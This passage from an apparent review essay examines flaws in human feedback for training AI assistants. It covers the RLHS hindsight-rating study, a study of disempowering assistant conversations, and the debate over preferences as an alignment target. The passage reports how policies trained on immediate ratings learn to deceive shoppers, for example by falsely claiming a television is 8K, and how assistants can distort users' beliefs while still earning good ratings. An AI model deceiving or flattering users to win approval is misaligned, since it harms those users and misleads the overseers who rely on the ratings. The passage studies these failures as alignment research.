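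This case also gives cautious support for using expert judges. The testers noticed something that the aggregate ratings did not show, but they could not describe it clearly. Companies rarely publish anything about releases where testers had vague doubts and nothing went wrong, so one success is weak evidence of how often such doubts are justified. Asking testers a more specific question, such as whether an answer would have been different if the user had held the opposite view, might give developers clearer grounds for delaying a release.

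### Asking again after the outcome

People sometimes rate bad advice highly because they haven't yet followed it. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. If a chatbot says so, the shopper leaves without a television, mildly disappointed. If it falsely claims that the second television is 8K, the shopper buys that one and gives the chatbot the top rating. Training on ratings collected at that moment rewards the lie, whereas ratings collected after the television arrives would penalize it.

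Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain this as a difference between two ways of estimating value. Let $s$ be the true state of the world, such as whether the television really is 8K, and $U(s)$ the value to the person of what follows. A rating given straight after the conversation reflects

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \,\sim\, \text{the person's beliefs}}\,[U(s)]$$

whereas a rating given in hindsight reflects

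$$\mathbb{E}_{s \,\sim\, \text{what happens}}\,[U(s)]$$

The chatbot can raise the immediate rating by changing the person's beliefs, even if the outcome is no better, but to raise the hindsight rating it has to help the person make a better choice.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow and may expose people to harm, so the researchers simulated them. A language model played the customer, chose whether to buy, and compared the service it received from two chatbots. The researchers trained one policy on comparisons made before the customer learned whether the purchase met its needs, and another on comparisons made afterwards. A purchase scored −1 if it failed to meet the customer's requirement and between 0 and 1 if it met it, depending on the price. Buying nothing scored 0. As training on the earlier comparisons continued, satisfaction rose while the score fell below zero.

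They then tested both kinds of policy on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants questioned a chatbot about products whose features they could not see, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and were allowed to return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

| Policy trained on | First rating | Second rating | Score of the decision | Regret rate |
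|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two policies did equally well on the first rating. On the second rating, they differed by more than a point, and the policy with the higher objective score was rated higher. People's first ratings of the policy trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with how well their decisions turned out.

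The human study is good evidence that a second judgement can reveal a failure the first one misses. It is weaker evidence about RLHF as developers practise it, because a language model supplied all the training feedback, even for the policy labelled RLHF. The scenarios also suit the method unusually well, because the chatbot knew the facts, the customer could not check them, and each purchase clearly met the requirement or didn't.

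Outcomes are often less clear outside such experiments. Good medical or financial advice can be followed by bad luck, and a person who rates it afterwards may blame the adviser. Averaging over many cases reduces this problem, but it needs a lot of data, and some outcomes take years to appear. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes help even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the policy's answer cannot influence the simulation's errors. This removes the incentive to deceive the person giving feedback, but if the simulation overstates the value of expensive televisions, the policy will still learn to recommend them.

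### Harm that people do not notice

A second judgement only helps if people find out that something went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, examined conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, in which people might not find out. The study calls a person *disempowered* in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not truly her own, or her actions conflict with her values. An assistant could contribute by confirming a delusion, declaring a user's partner "toxic", or writing private messages that the user sends word for word.

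Language models classified 1.5 million conversations by their potential to disempower users. The most common severe form, a potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for each of the three forms of disempowerment were rated thumbs-up more often than average.

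Ratings were well below average when there were signs that an assistant had actually distorted a user's value judgements or actions. The researchers attribute this to the regret that users often expressed in these conversations. Some who had sent messages drafted by Claude, for instance, wrote that the words were not really theirs. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave better ratings than average, and most of them kept believing them. Asking people again would therefore probably have caught many of the bad messages but few of the false beliefs, which would have to be checked against the facts.

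The ratings do not show that disempowerment itself pleases people. Users chose which conversations to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Someone in distress may have been grateful for warmth or practical help that came with bad advice. Some people may also want to hand over certain decisions, and Sharma and colleagues do not regard doing so as harmful in itself.

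They also tested whether a reward model (which they call a preference model) favours disempowering answers. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that were likely to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used best-of-n sampling to select the answers that the reward model scored highest. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much.

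This is only somewhat more reassuring than the users' ratings suggest. The reward model did not encourage disempowering answers, but it did not reliably discourage them either. The language model that classified the answers was inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect. Choosing the best of 32 answers also moves the policy by a KL divergence of only about 2.5. Reinforcement learning usually moves a policy much further, and the experiment did not test the effect of moving it that far.

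### Whether preferences are the right target

All these checks assume that people's preferences would be a good guide if people were well enough informed. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target even then. Their argument has four main premises:

1. People construct their preferences from values, reasons and social norms, so preferences are not basic.
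2. A reward function puts every option on a single scale, but people cannot always weigh their values against one another.
3. Preferences change over time, and an AI system can influence how they change.
4. Some preferences are unacceptable, or result from oppression or addiction, and a theory that only describes how to satisfy preferences cannot identify them.

If these premises are right, developers need some other standard to decide which preferences an AI system should serve, and that standard is the real target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using the norms that suit the system's role. For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, who respects people's values and autonomy and refuses to help them harm others. They want stakeholders to negotiate these norms, which would also have to settle conflicts between groups.

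They add that labellers already work in roughly this way. A labeller who compares two answers for helpfulness or truthfulness judges how well each meets a standard, and may have no personal use for either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts this interpretation and points out that preference data stays fixed while users and the world change.

The first premise is weaker, because preferences can derive from values and still be a reliable sign of them. The second matters little for narrow tasks, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people buying groceries can usually trade quality against cost. It matters more when someone is deciding whether to give up a career to care for a parent, because an assistant's scores for the two options may imply knowledge that nobody has.

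The third premise is the most damaging to a test based on approval. If a policy can change what people want, it can earn approval by making them easier to please. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also argues that checking whether a system satisfies expressed preferences cannot show whether it respects people's agency or shapes their desires. A blind comparison run before and after months of use could show approval rising for either kind of system.

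Defenders of preferences can reply that the target should be *informed* preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter through. This covers the shopper misled about the television and anyone else whose preferences rest on a mistake. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) warns that a system that simply imitates people's choices will also copy their lapses, but that objection applies more to raw choices than to considered ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences a partial solution. They think the idea fails when someone's values really change, because neither the old nor the new preferences are then better informed than the other.

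Another reply is that stakeholders can agree on norms for a good assistant only if someone asks what they would accept, and that their informed preferences are the best available evidence of this. People also differ in how well they can put their wishes into words, and *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports that information about their actual choices can help an AI agent act as they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept this use of preferences, since they describe the preferences researchers collect as information about what people care about.

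The two sides therefore disagree more about what to do when a well-informed person wants something a good assistant would not provide than about what data to collect. Suppose a man understands the risks of having an assistant make all his decisions and still wants it to. The assistant should comply if the target is informed preferences, but if the target is the norms of its role, the answer depends on whether stakeholders think a good assistant would agree to his request.

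Researchers could look for such cases by asking some judges which answer they would want for themselves and others which answer a good assistant would give. Changing the wording does not always have the intended effect, as the delivery-game experiments showed, so researchers would also need to check how judges understood each question. Where the two groups still disagreed, the developer could not determine which verdict to follow by collecting more data.
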